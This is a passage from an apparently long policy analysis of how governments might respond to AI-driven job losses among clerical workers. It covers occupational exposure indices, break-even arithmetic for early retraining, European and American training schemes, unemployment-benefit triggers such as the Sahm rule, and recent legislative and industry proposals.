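| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
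| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

A ministry that used only exposure scores would give marketing managers slightly higher priority than secretaries. If both lost their jobs, the managers would usually have more savings and more kinds of work open to them.

Manning and Aguirre's estimate of 6.1 million depends heavily on how they built the index. In another version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, they count 3.3 million workers, or 2.5%, as both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. In the larger version, the 2.5 million general office clerks are only three percentiles below the cut-off, so a small change in method could remove all of them from the count. Clerical and administrative workers dominate the group in both versions, and this finding is a better basis for policy than either total.

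The index also inherits the weaknesses of the 2023 exposure scores, and its measure of capacity is based mostly on research into isolated job losses. A payroll clerk who loses her job today might become a receptionist or a secretary. If AI reduces employment in all three occupations at once, she will compete with displaced receptionists and secretaries for the remaining office work. Manning and colleagues accept that the number of available jobs may then matter more than workers' characteristics.

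The workers the index identifies as exposed and poorly placed are spread widely across the United States. They make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment in metropolitan and smaller urban areas, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten of those areas. Their share is highest in college towns and state capitals, which employ many administrative staff, but large cities have the most such workers in total. Funding only the areas with the highest shares would therefore miss most of these workers.

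Manning and colleagues suggest that governments could use such measures to decide who is eligible for help with changing jobs. Under that rule, a 30-year-old office clerk with a year's pay in savings would qualify, but a 58-year-old systems manager with debts and only one previous employer would not. The index is better suited to decisions about whole occupations, such as where to collect more data or which unions and employers to talk to first. When someone registers as unemployed, a caseworker can ask about their savings directly.

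The four components are also more useful separately than as a total. Payroll clerks who lack savings need income while they look for work, and those whose skills are too specialised may need training. Help with moving or commuting might do more than either for clerks who have few other employers nearby.

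## Retraining workers before their jobs go

Clerks who retrain before they are dismissed can earn a wage while they study, but the course may be largely wasted on those who keep their jobs. Germany, France and the European Union have tried to limit this waste by directing early retraining to people whose jobs seem likely to go, and each uses different evidence to identify them.

### When early training pays

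Suppose a course costs $8,000, including the working hours a clerk misses. It is worth $30,000 to her if she loses her job, because it gets her a better one sooner, and $2,000 if she keeps it, because she does her present work slightly better. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If p is her chance of losing the job, the course pays for itself when

30,000p + 2,000(1 − p) > 8,000
p > (8,000 − 2,000) ÷ (30,000 − 2,000) = 0.214, or about 21%.

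In the region with 4,000 clerks, 15% will lose their jobs within two years, so training all of them would result in an average net loss of $1,800 per clerk. Of the 800 clerks whom the forecast flagged, 30% will lose their jobs, and training them results in an average net gain of $2,400 each. The forecast is useful because it identifies a group above the threshold. A forecast that correctly gave every clerk a risk between 10% and 20% would not change the decision, because they would all be below the threshold.

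A slow course raises the threshold. If many clerks lose their jobs before they finish, the course might be worth only $22,000 to a displaced clerk. Early training then pays only if a clerk's chance of losing their job is above 6,000 ÷ 20,000 = 30%, so the agency breaks even on the clerks it flagged.

These calculations compare early training with no training at all, but an agency can also wait and train only the clerks who lose their jobs. Suppose the course is worth $20,000 to them at that point, because they spend longer out of work. Waiting then gains $12,000 for each clerk who loses her job and costs nothing for the others. On average, per clerk:

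gain from training early = 28,000p − 6,000
gain from waiting = 12,000p

Early training does better only when p is above 6,000 ÷ 16,000 = 37.5%. For the flagged clerks, p is 30%, so waiting gains $3,600 each and early training $2,400. If a late course were worth only $12,000, perhaps because hundreds of other clerks were by then applying for the same vacancies, the threshold would fall to 25%. Supporters of early retraining therefore have to show both that training works and that it works much less well after a dismissal.

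A vague forecast strengthens the case for waiting. Suppose the agency knows only that the clerks' risk is equally likely to be 10% or 40%, an average of 25%. Training them now would lose $3,200 per clerk if the risk is 10% and gain $5,200 if it is 40%, for an average gain of $1,000. If the agency will learn the true risk in three months, and a course started then would still finish in time, it can wait and train the clerks only if the risk is 40%, which raises the average gain to $2,600.

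### What training achieves

Most evidence on training comes from people who had already lost their jobs. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined more than 200 studies of active labour-market programmes. It found that average effects were close to zero in the short run and more positive two to three years after people finished a programme. Programmes that build skills had larger average gains.

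The delay favours starting early, since a clerk who waits until she is dismissed to retrain may not benefit for several years. Part of the delay probably occurs because training takes time away from job-hunting, which matters less to someone who still has a job. But Card and colleagues also found larger effects for people who had been unemployed for a long time. Early retraining is meant for workers who are still employed, so the average effect may overstate what they would gain.

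Randomised trials of sector-based programmes in the United States have produced some of the most encouraging results. These programmes screen applicants, train them for particular jobs that local employers need to fill, and help them get those jobs. In several trials, participants later earned over a tenth more than similar applicants rejected by lottery, largely because they moved into better-paid kinds of work. However, the programmes screen out many people who seem unlikely to finish, which limits how widely these results apply. Most participants were also unemployed or in low-paid work, whereas an experienced payroll clerk has more to lose by starting again in another industry.

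*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on workers in AI-exposed occupations. It covers 1.9 million periods of training funded by the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act between 2012 and 2024, and compares trainees with similar people who had asked for help but received only job-search assistance. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common highly exposed trainees, and that movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed.

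Training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 a quarter in 2022–24. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, and less to courses in skills that complement AI. The difference could change a decision about early training, because a displaced worker would need two and a half years to gain the $30,000 in the invented example at $3,000 a quarter, but seven and a half years at $1,000.

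Planners shouldn't rely on the higher figure. As in the Flemish study, trainees may have been more motivated than the people they were compared with. An earlier version of the study (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, 2025) found that the gains came mostly from the most recent years, when employers were competing hardest for staff. A wave of AI layoffs could leave workers competing for jobs instead. But Card and colleagues found that programmes are more likely to show positive effects in a recession, so it isn't clear whether a slump would make retraining more or less effective.

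*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines the same federal programme but measures how routine people's work was rather than using AI exposure scores, partly because AI had little or no effect on employment before 2023. Routineness is a better guide to the automation that workers faced in those years. By the same reasoning, most of the trainees whom Hyman, Lahey and colleagues call exposed were not leaving jobs threatened by AI. Their results show that office clerks and cashiers can gain from retraining, but not yet how they fare when AI is shrinking several office occupations at once.

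### Germany's test of what technology can replace

Germany widened its subsidies for training employed workers on 1 January 2019. The ministry's draft of the law, *Qualifizierungschancengesetz* (Bundesregierung, 2018), argued that when technology advances faster than occupations change, workers' qualifications increasingly determine their chances of employment. A further law followed in 2020. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) describes the resulting subsidy as aimed at people who work in occupations that technology can replace or who are affected by structural change in some other way. The employment agency could pay up to the full cost of a course longer than 120 hours, depending on the size of the firm.

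The research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, known as the IAB, publishes a measure of how much of an occupation's work technology could replace. Experts judge whether an existing computer or computer-controlled machine could do all of each core task, and the occupation's score is the share of core tasks that pass this test. If a payroll clerk had eight core tasks and machines could fully take over six of them, the score would be 75%. This test is stricter than that of Eloundou and colleagues, who counted a task as exposed if AI could halve the time it takes. But the IAB score counts every core task equally, regardless of how much time each takes, and the scores available in 2022 were based on the technology of 2019.

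The score would be a poor way to ration training places. Among the 3,012 German workers Lergetporer and colleagues surveyed, the average score was 51%, and about half worked in occupations that scored 50% or more. Earlier research had found that the score helps predict employment growth, but like other exposure scores, it doesn't show whether or when anyone will be dismissed.

Germany reformed the system on 1 April 2024, according to *FAQ Weiterbildungsförderung Beschäftigter (§ 82 SGB III)* (2024), a guide from the employers' confederation BDA. The reform kept the training subsidy but simplified it. The bill sent to the Bundestag introduced fixed rates and reduced the number of possible combinations so that more firms would use the subsidy. The reform also added *Qualifizierungsgeld*, an allowance for workplaces where structural change threatens jobs. This allowance depends on an agreement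 within the company, according to *Neuerungen bei der Weiterbildungsförderung für Beschäftigte und der Berufsausbildung junger Menschen* (2023) from the trade union confederation DGB.

This is a sensible change, because people inside a firm usually know more about its plans than anyone could learn from a national table. But many firms have no union or works council to negotiate with. Arpaci and Tolke (2026) argue in *Qualifizieren für die Transformation* that collective bargaining has to cover more workers for the new measures to work everywhere. They also call for research into how to make staff more willing to train.

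### France's scheme that few firms joined

In January 2021, France began a scheme called Transitions collectives, or Transco, that relied on employers to predict which jobs were at risk. Workers in jobs that their firm listed as fragile could volunteer to retrain for up to two years for an occupation in demand locally. They kept their full wage up to twice the minimum wage, and 90% above that. Workers on the main version of the scheme could also return to their old employer afterwards (Turlan, 2022, *Collective transition*).

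The state subsidised small firms most generously. According to a budget document published by the Assemblée nationale, it paid all training and wage costs for firms with fewer than 300 employees. Firms with 300 to 1,000 employees paid 25% of these costs for courses of up to a year and 10% for longer ones. Larger firms paid 60% and 30%.

Hardly anyone used Transco. By the end of summer 2021, only 64 firms had registered on its website. In February 2022 the government simplified the rules and let firms with fewer than 300 employees list their fragile jobs without negotiating an agreement. Even so, only about 340 firms had joined after three years, and in 2024 the scheme funded 335 people. That year, the state funded 15,529 people through a separate scheme in which workers plan their own career change. That scheme rejected 44% of applications and Transco only 5%, so a lack of money doesn't explain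 Transco's low numbers.

In Nouvelle-Aquitaine, potential participants dropped out at each stage. The local body that ran the scheme contacted all 2,000 firms it had identified as in difficulty, but only 46 joined. About 1,000 workers attended information meetings, about 200 of them met a careers adviser and about 100 applied for funding.

Transitions Pro Nouvelle-Aquitaine's *Transitions collectives* (2024) gives three reasons why employers didn't join. They feared that joining would make them look as if they were failing and that too many staff would leave at once, and many found it hard to predict which jobs would go. Some of those that didn't join later dismissed the workers concerned. A firm that names its accounts department as fragile may lose its best accountants first, and its customers may start looking for other suppliers. Employers therefore have reasons not to share their predictions,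 even when they are confident of them.

The northern region of Hauts-de-France accounted for 211 of the 335 people funded in 2024, partly because of the work of local organisations, according to the budget document. In a survey of participants in the Paris region, 84% said they were satisfied and 44% already had a new job. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have found work anyway.

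The budget document gives an average cost of €27,804 per person, but every region has equal weight in this figure, regardless of how many people it funded. Dividing the total spending by the 335 participants gives about €20,700, most of which probably went on wages. If the course in the invented example cost 20,700 instead of 8,000, with the same benefits, a worker's chance of losing her job would have to exceed 67% before early training was worth its cost. Two years of study could well be worth more than the example assumes, but a scheme this expensive still needs a fairly reliable prediction of who will lose their jobs.

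According to Ucanss' *La période de reconversion* (2025), a law of October 2025 created a replacement, the *période de reconversion*, planned to start on 1 January 2026. It would let a worker retrain for another job in the same firm, or try one in a new firm while her old employer keeps her contract open. Employers could find this easier to accept, because they keep the workers who retrain for another job in the same firm.

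### The European fund and American training money

The European Union relies on a much more certain warning, an employer's own plan to dismiss workers. Its Globalisation Adjustment Fund used to help people only after they had lost their jobs. Since May 2026, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026), it can also pay to train people who are about to lose them. The employer must already have told workers' representatives in writing how many people it plans to dismiss and in which categories. Normally at least 200 workers in one firm and one country must be at risk, though the rules allow exceptions for small labour markets and small firms.

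False positives should be rare when a firm has a written redundancy plan, but the process is slow. The firm has up to 14 weeks after notifying the authorities to request help, the national government then has 15 working days to apply, and the European Commission has another 50 working days to assess the application. If everyone uses the full time, this takes about 27 weeks, and the EU must still approve the money. Many workers could have lost their jobs by then. The regulation partly deals with this by keeping them eligible after their contracts end. A firm can also start the training earlier and claim the cost later, but it risks paying for everything itself if the application fails.

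The fund pays at most €4 million per firm, per country, per year, which is €20,000 each for 200 workers. The firm must supply the national share of the cost, which may be difficult for a firm already cutting jobs. The money cannot be used for allowances or short-time work, and at least 40% of the fund is initially reserved for people who have already lost their jobs. The law behind the fund expires at the end of 2027, so there may be little time to learn whether helping workers before they lose their jobs works.

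American rules on publicly funded training focus more on the job a worker is training for than on the one she is leaving. Under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, a course generally has to lead to an occupation that the local workforce board considers in demand, locally or somewhere the worker is willing to move. The Act's main programme for displaced workers can also help people who have received a layoff notice, and local boards may spend up to a fifth of certain funds on training people who are still in work. An office clerk who has no layoff notice and no employer interested in training her would usually have to pay for her own course, even if her exposure score is high.

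Under the American rule, no one has to prove that a particular job will disappear, but the rule depends on the board correctly predicting which occupations will still need workers when the trainees finish.

### Telling workers about the risk

Workers can also act on a forecast if they know about it. In May and June 2022, Lergetporer and colleagues asked the German workers in their survey what share of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do. Two-thirds gave a figure more than five percentage points below the IAB score, and only 11% came within five points of it. The gap was largest for people in highly automatable occupations, whose median guess was 30% when the median score was 75%.

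The researchers then told a randomly chosen group the score for their own occupation. Everyone estimated how likely they were, within two years, to take a course of at least 120 hours to improve their skills, or to retrain for a different occupation. The table separates workers in occupations that scored below 50% from those in occupations that scored 50% or more.

| | Less automatable occupations | Highly automatable occupations |
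|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of further training, without the information | 44.1% | 37.6% |
| Effect of the information (percentage points) | −0.1 | +4.6 |
| Stated chance of retraining, without the information | 28.8% | 25.6% |
| Effect of the information (percentage points) | +1.5 | +5.2 |

The information therefore closed most of the gap between the two groups. Workers also became willing to give up slightly more of their wages while training, 10.9% rather than 9.6%. The effects on training plans appeared only among people under 60 and those without the qualifications to enter university.

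These are changes in what people said minutes after reading a number, and the researchers did not check whether anyone enrolled. Informed workers were no more likely than others to ask for details of courses and funding. Lack of information wasn't the main obstacle. Over three-quarters of the uninformed group already agreed that further training helps people keep up with structural change. When asked what stood in their way, 45% of workers cited money, 45% a lack of support from their employer and 35% a lack of time. About 40% did not want to take part in anything the employment agency offered. A letter about automation would probably get more workers into training if it came with a funded place on a course.

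Such a letter could also mislead, because a clerk may read a score of 75% as a 75% chance of dismissal. In the experiment, people in highly automatable occupations became more worried about their future at work. An agency that sends scores should also explain how often people in each occupation have been losing their jobs.

### Choosing what to train for

The researchers also asked workers which occupation they would retrain for. Workers who had learned their own score chose occupations that were no less automatable than those chosen by uninformed workers. The researchers suggest that people know little about the prospects of other occupations. This is a serious objection to early retraining, because a clerk who retrains for another shrinking occupation may end up worse off than if she had not retrained.

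Officials don't necessarily know which jobs will last. The Bureau of Labor Statistics once projected growth for secretaries just before their numbers fell. Per Scholas, one of the organisations that did well in the American sector-based trials, trained people for computer support jobs, and the Bureau now expects chatbots to take over some of that work. Advice on reskilling is also often too vague to use, according to a commentary in the Miami Herald. One consulting firm it cites recommends "AI fluency" together with human qualities such as creativity and ethical judgement, which does little to help a dismissed clerk choose a course.

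Uncertainty about whether the new occupation will last raises the break-even threshold. Suppose there is a 25% chance that jobs in the new occupation will disappear too, making the course worthless to a clerk who has lost her old job. The course's expected value to her falls from $30,000 to $22,500, and early training pays only above a threshold of 6,000 ÷ 20,500, or about 29%. The 800 flagged clerks, at 30%, are just above it.

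One response is to teach skills that many occupations use, such as spreadsheets, writing or dealing with customers, in courses short enough to be cheap. Suppose a short course costs $2,000 and is worth $8,000 to a clerk who loses her job and $1,500 to one who keeps it. The net gain is $6,000 in the first case and the net loss is $500 in the second, so the course pays whenever the chance of losing the job is above 500 ÷ 6,500, or about 8%. The agency could offer it to all 4,000 clerks without predicting who will be dismissed, and would gain about $1.9 million in total. Giving the $8,000 course to the 800 flagged clerks would gain about as much, but would cost $6.4 million instead of $8 million.

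The result depends heavily on the course being useful to people who keep their jobs. If it were worth only $500 to them, the threshold would rise to 20%, and offering the course to everyone would lose money.

The evidence is better for short courses than for general ones. In Flanders, vocational courses of less than six months added more time in work than longer ones did, but those courses taught particular occupations, as did the successful American programmes. In the earlier version of the study by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general courses. This is some support for general training, but it doesn't show that a spreadsheet course would help a payroll clerk find work when other clerks have taken it too.

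Training clerks in stages would reduce the risk of preparing them for the wrong occupation. The regional agency could offer them careers advice and a short course now, preferably one that counts towards several longer qualifications. It could reserve most places on the longer, more expensive courses for people whose employers have announced cuts or stopped replacing clerks who leave. It could choose which occupations to teach only after local employers have said whom they will hire. The short course would take clerks a few weeks and leave those who later lose their jobs with less of the longer course to complete.

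## Income support that expands when an indicator crosses a threshold

A clerk who loses her job needs money for rent whether or not anyone foresaw the loss. Legislators can therefore decide in advance how much support to give at each level of unemployment. A rule that automatically starts or extends support when the unemployment figures reach a set level is called a trigger.

A legislature can set the duration of unemployment benefits without a forecast if the law ties it to the unemployment rate. For example, the law could provide 26 weeks of benefits if unemployment next year is 4% and 52 weeks if it is 8%. Without such a rule, it would need a forecast to choose between the two durations now. The legislature still has to choose the indicator and the threshold, and a poor choice can exclude people the law was meant to help.

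### Extended Benefits in the United States

Most American states pay up to 26 weeks of unemployment benefit. Extended Benefits, which Congress created in 1970, adds 13 or 20 weeks in states where unemployment is high. The programme uses two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate is the share of workers covered by unemployment insurance who are receiving regular benefits, and the total unemployment rate is the usual official one. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) gives the thresholds for both.

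| Trigger | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for all states | Insured rate of 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of 6% | None | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either previous year | 13 |
| Optional, with the 6.5% trigger | Total rate of 8% | Same as for 6.5% | 20 |

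The comparison with earlier years, or look-back, stops states with permanently high unemployment from paying extra weeks all the time, but it also ends the extra weeks when a rise in unemployment lasts. For example, if a state's insured rate has been 3% for years, then rises to 5.5% and stays there, the new rate is 183% of the earlier average in the first year. In the second year, it is 129% of the average of 3% and 5.5%. In the third, it is 100%, so the compulsory trigger switches off even though just as many people are out of work. If AI raised unemployment permanently, the look-back would end the extra weeks after about two years.

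### Late starts and early stops

The recession of 2008–09 began in December 2007, and in June 2008 Congress passed a separate emergency programme rather than rely on Extended Benefits. In a reform plan, the Office of Senator Bennet (2024) argues that extended benefits grow too slowly and too little when the economy worsens, so severe downturns still require an act of Congress.

Emergency aid also depends on Congress to renew it. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Congressional decisions after the Great Recession led to cutoffs of UI aid*, 27 states offered no extended benefits in 2014 but would have done so if the benefits had lasted until unemployment fell to 6%. There were still seven such states in 2016.

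In 2020, unemployment rose much faster than a 13-week average could. Mass layoffs began in March, but Extended Benefits began on 7 June in California and 14 June in Arizona, according to the Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020) for October. The delay did limited harm because people laid off in March usually had months of regular benefits left, and Congress had already added emergency weeks for those who ran out.

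Ending benefits early was a more serious fault. Arizona's Extended Benefits ended on 12 December 2020. According to the Department of Labor's notice for the following week, the state's total unemployment rate was 7.4%, but its insured rate was only 4.2%. The optional trigger based on total unemployment would have kept the benefits going.

In *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, Bell, Hedin and colleagues trace the problem in 33 states to the insured rate, which leaves out people on extended benefits. Suppose a state has 100,000 insured workers, of whom 6,000 receive regular benefits. If 2,000 of them use up those benefits over the next six months and move to the extension, the insured rate falls from 6% to 4% and the extension ends, even though nobody has found a job. Payments then stop at once, even for people with weeks of entitlement left. In some states, up to 30% of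 people on unemployment benefits were losing access to Extended Benefits.

States could avoid some of this by adopting the optional triggers, but they normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits. When the federal government paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted more responsive triggers but set them to expire when the full funding ended. Full federal funding would probably do more to make the programme reliable than a better formula that states are free to reject.

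Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework on AI and jobs, cites evidence that households cut their spending sharply when benefits run out. It also cites research which found that benefit extensions in both crises did little to discourage job search, which strengthens the case against stopping them too early.

A rule for withdrawing the extra support would be safer with a second indicator. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would cut the number of weeks of benefits only if unemployment had fallen and the share of prime-age adults with a job had risen. The second condition is useful because unemployment also falls when people give up looking for work.

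### The Sahm rule and its false alarm

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger for sending payments to households early in a recession. It switches on when

average unemployment rate over the past three months − lowest three-month average in the past year ≥ 0.5 percentage points

The rule can trigger while unemployment is still low because it measures a rise in unemployment instead of its level. It triggered in the spring of 2008, when unemployment was about 5%. In 2020 it triggered with the April figures, published in early May, about a month before California's Extended Benefits began.

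In July 2024 the Sahm rule appears to have given a false alarm. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), which was 0.53 points above the past year's lowest three-month average of 3.6%. That was enough to trigger the rule, but the economy kept growing for the rest of the year. Part of the rise came from more people looking for work, many of them immigrants, rather than from layoffs. Sahm had warned that this could happen.

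A false alarm costs much less when it triggers a benefit extension than when it triggers retraining. If the 2024 signal had led to 13 extra weeks of benefits, only people still unemployed after using up their regular benefits would have received them.

Like the look-back, the Sahm rule can turn off while unemployment is still high. If the rate rises from 4% to 5% and stays there, the lowest average of the past year will also reach 5% after about a year, and the signal will disappear.

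### Job losses too concentrated to move the national rate

Suppose an occupation with 5% of the country's workers goes from 3% to 9% unemployment and nothing else changes. The national rate rises by

0.05 × (9 − 3) = 0.3 percentage points

In a labour force of 170 million, that is 510,000 more people out of work. This would be a disaster for the occupation but would not set off the Sahm rule. The occupation's unemployment rate would have to reach 13% to raise the national rate by half a point, and 53% to raise the national rate from 4% to 6.5%, the level at which one of the optional triggers for Extended Benefits applies.

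Even these figures are based on the assumption that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for one. The insured rate would also exclude young people whom employers never hired.

### Triggers for an occupation, industry or region

A trigger for a single occupation would detect such a loss, but the data are noisy. If a monthly survey interviewed 200 different payroll clerks each time, and their true unemployment rate stayed at 4%, the measured rate would still rise by two points or more from one month to the next nearly a fifth of the time. An agency that watched 20 such occupations with a two-point threshold could expect three or four false alarms a month. Averaging over a year would remove most of them but delay the help.

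Data on benefit claims avoid sampling error but often record occupations too broadly. California's tracker, for example, groups bookkeepers with stock clerks. Claimants also report their own occupations, which gives them a reason to misreport if benefits differ by occupation. If payroll clerks got 52 weeks of benefits and stock clerks got 26, some stock clerks would probably say they had worked in payroll.

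Limiting support to jobs lost to AI would also require proof of the cause, and Brookings points out that all current trackers rely on indirect indicators, such as layoffs in exposed occupations. Employers know more about why they cut jobs, but they would have a financial interest in what they report. American states charge employers higher taxes when more of their former workers claim benefits, so if a national AI fund paid those benefits instead, a firm could save money by blaming AI for ordinary layoffs. If blaming AI led to a levy, firms would stop mentioning it, and New York's experience suggests that they tend not to mention it even without one.

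Regional triggers are a reasonable compromise. In a region with a labour force of 100,000, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.6 points if 600 clerks became unemployed, enough to trigger a local version of the Sahm rule. Unemployment estimates for small areas are also noisy, but officials would not have to classify workers' occupations or prove why they lost their jobs. The rule would suit a town that depends on one insurer, but it would still miss job losses among clerks spread across the country.

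### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Senator Bennet, 2025) describes the most detailed American proposal, a bill not specific to AI that would add up to 52 weeks to regular unemployment benefits in four steps. The bill would also add 13 weeks in every state when a version of the Sahm rule is triggered. The federal government would pay the whole cost. The bill would count people on extended benefits in the insured unemployment rate, remove that rate's look-back requirement, and let people finish the weeks they were entitled to after a trigger switched off.

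These changes would fix most of the faults that appeared in 2020, but not the problem of concentrated losses. A separate part of the bill would help with that by paying $250 a week to jobseekers who don't qualify for ordinary benefits, including people looking for a first job, even if unemployment hasn't risen.

Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats built on this bill in October 2026 with the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would also pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). To pay these wages, officials would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to AI. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

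OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, suggests support that expands when disruption from AI passes "defined thresholds", but does not specify them. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 uses the general unemployment rate as its main trigger, which avoids having to prove that AI is the cause.

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bill, by level | Unemployment rate | 5.5%, 6.5%, 7.5% or 8.5% | 13, 26, 39 or 52 extra weeks |
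| 2025 bill, by change | Rise in national unemployment | 0.5 points above the past year's low | 13 extra weeks |
| Wyden bill, top level | Unemployment rate | 8.5% | Benefits for up to 52 weeks |
| Anthropic, first tier | Unemployment rate | About 5% | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping workers, capital accounts |
| Anthropic, second tier | Unemployment rate | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid to hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
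| Anthropic, third tier | Unemployment rate | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly with new taxes |
| OpenAI | Disruption caused by AI | Not given | Cash, training, wage insurance |

Anthropic's second tier includes help for particular industries where AI is displacing many workers, but it starts only when national unemployment reaches about 10%. Even if everyone in the occupation that employs 5% of workers lost their jobs, a national rate of 4% would rise only to about 8.9%. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but gives no thresholds for them. Aid to an industry should have a trigger based on conditions in that industry or in the places that depend on it.

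Other proposals leave more of the design open. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a national unemployment insurance system that expands automatically when layoffs spike. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* reports that in December 2026 a task force run jointly by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the chip company NVIDIA recommended changes to unemployment insurance and AI-specific adjustment assistance.

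Companies that sell AI or its chips have an interest in these plans, because support that starts only after unemployment has risen lets them keep selling in the meantime, and taxpayers may bear most of the cost. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) found that many readers of OpenAI's paper were asking how far to trust OpenAI's motives. Anthropic says it would support rules to slow displacement at around 10% unemployment and will pay its fair share, but it isn't yet ready to advocate any of the taxes it lists. A legislature can use the companies' ideas but should set the thresholds itself.

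### Wage insurance and short-time work

Wage insurance temporarily pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job with lower pay. For example, if the insurance covers half the gap, a clerk who earned $900 a week and finds a job at $700 gets $100 a week. The payment depends on a wage loss that has already happened, so nobody has to predict which occupations will shrink. The American survey of displaced workers found that such losses are common.

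The best American evidence on wage insurance comes from a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, which offered it only above a certain age. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), whose study Anthropic cites, compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those eligible went back to work sooner, and the programme paid for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Anthropic also notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance doesn't help people who can't find a job, so it can supplement unemployment benefits but not replace them.

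Short-time work lets an employer cut hours instead of jobs, while the government replaces part of the lost pay. A firm that needs a fifth less clerical work could put ten clerks on a four-day week instead of dismissing two. The 2025 bill would require every state to run such a scheme. Short-time work needs no forecast of who will lose a job, but it works well only if the lost work is likely to come back.

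Giupponi and Landais (2023) found that short-time work in Italy preserved jobs during a shock. But it also tended to support less productive firms, which became costly when the shock lasted. If software has permanently taken over a fifth of the clerical work, the subsidy mostly delays clerks' search for other jobs. An agency could still use it for a few months to let clerks train on their free day. For lasting automation, wage insurance is the better choice because it pays people to move to new jobs.

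### Whether the cause of job loss should matter

It is hard to justify giving a year of support to a payroll clerk who lost her job because her employer bought AI software, and six months to one who lost hers the same week because her employer went bankrupt. Both have the same rent to pay and apply for the same vacancies.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* adds the practical objection that governments may pick the wrong group. It gives the hypothetical example of a law that subsidised radiologists because people expected AI to replace them, when the subsidy turned out to be unnecessary. It recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for any shock instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise recommends protecting people who lose a job for any reason.

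Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* makes the main counterargument, that unemployment insurance was not designed to carry workers through lasting changes in the economy. This justifies offering some people longer support and retraining, but it doesn't justify asking why they lost their jobs. The second clerk also needs longer support if payroll vacancies have disappeared. An agency could extend help to all payroll clerks in a region when the share who find work within three months falls below a set level. Employers would find this measure harder to manipulate than a stated reason for a layoff, and it would include people who lost their jobs for several reasons at once.

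Testing the cause of a job loss also takes time, which makes it harder to deliver help quickly. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* includes quick delivery among the three lessons it draws from the failures of trade adjustment aid. The other two are to match the scale of the disruption and to let workers make their own choices.

The cause of job losses may still matter for deciding who pays for the support. Supporters quoted in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026) say the senator's bill would tax large technology companies to fund training and a stronger safety net. A government could spend money raised this way on everyone who loses a job, so caseworkers wouldn't have to decide whether AI was the cause.

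## Expert forecasts and scenarios of large-scale job loss

Triggers respond to job losses that have already begun. A government deciding whether it needs a much larger programme, such as a permanent income for people whom employers no longer want, would like to know in advance how likely mass job loss is. Past data help little because no economy has yet had machines that could do most office work, and official employment projections assume that technology advances at its historical pace. The alternative is to ask people to judge how likely such losses are.

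Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by how fundamentally highly respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. A politician could therefore find an expert to support almost any policy. It is easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones if they give numbers that someone can check later.

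### Asking, scoring and pooling

A forecasting question needs an event, a date and an agreed source for the answer. For an event, forecasters give a probability. For a quantity, such as the number of people in work, they usually give a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, which means they see an 80% chance that the result will fall between those two percentiles.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score:

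Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening, and says so, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain that it will happen would give an expected score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

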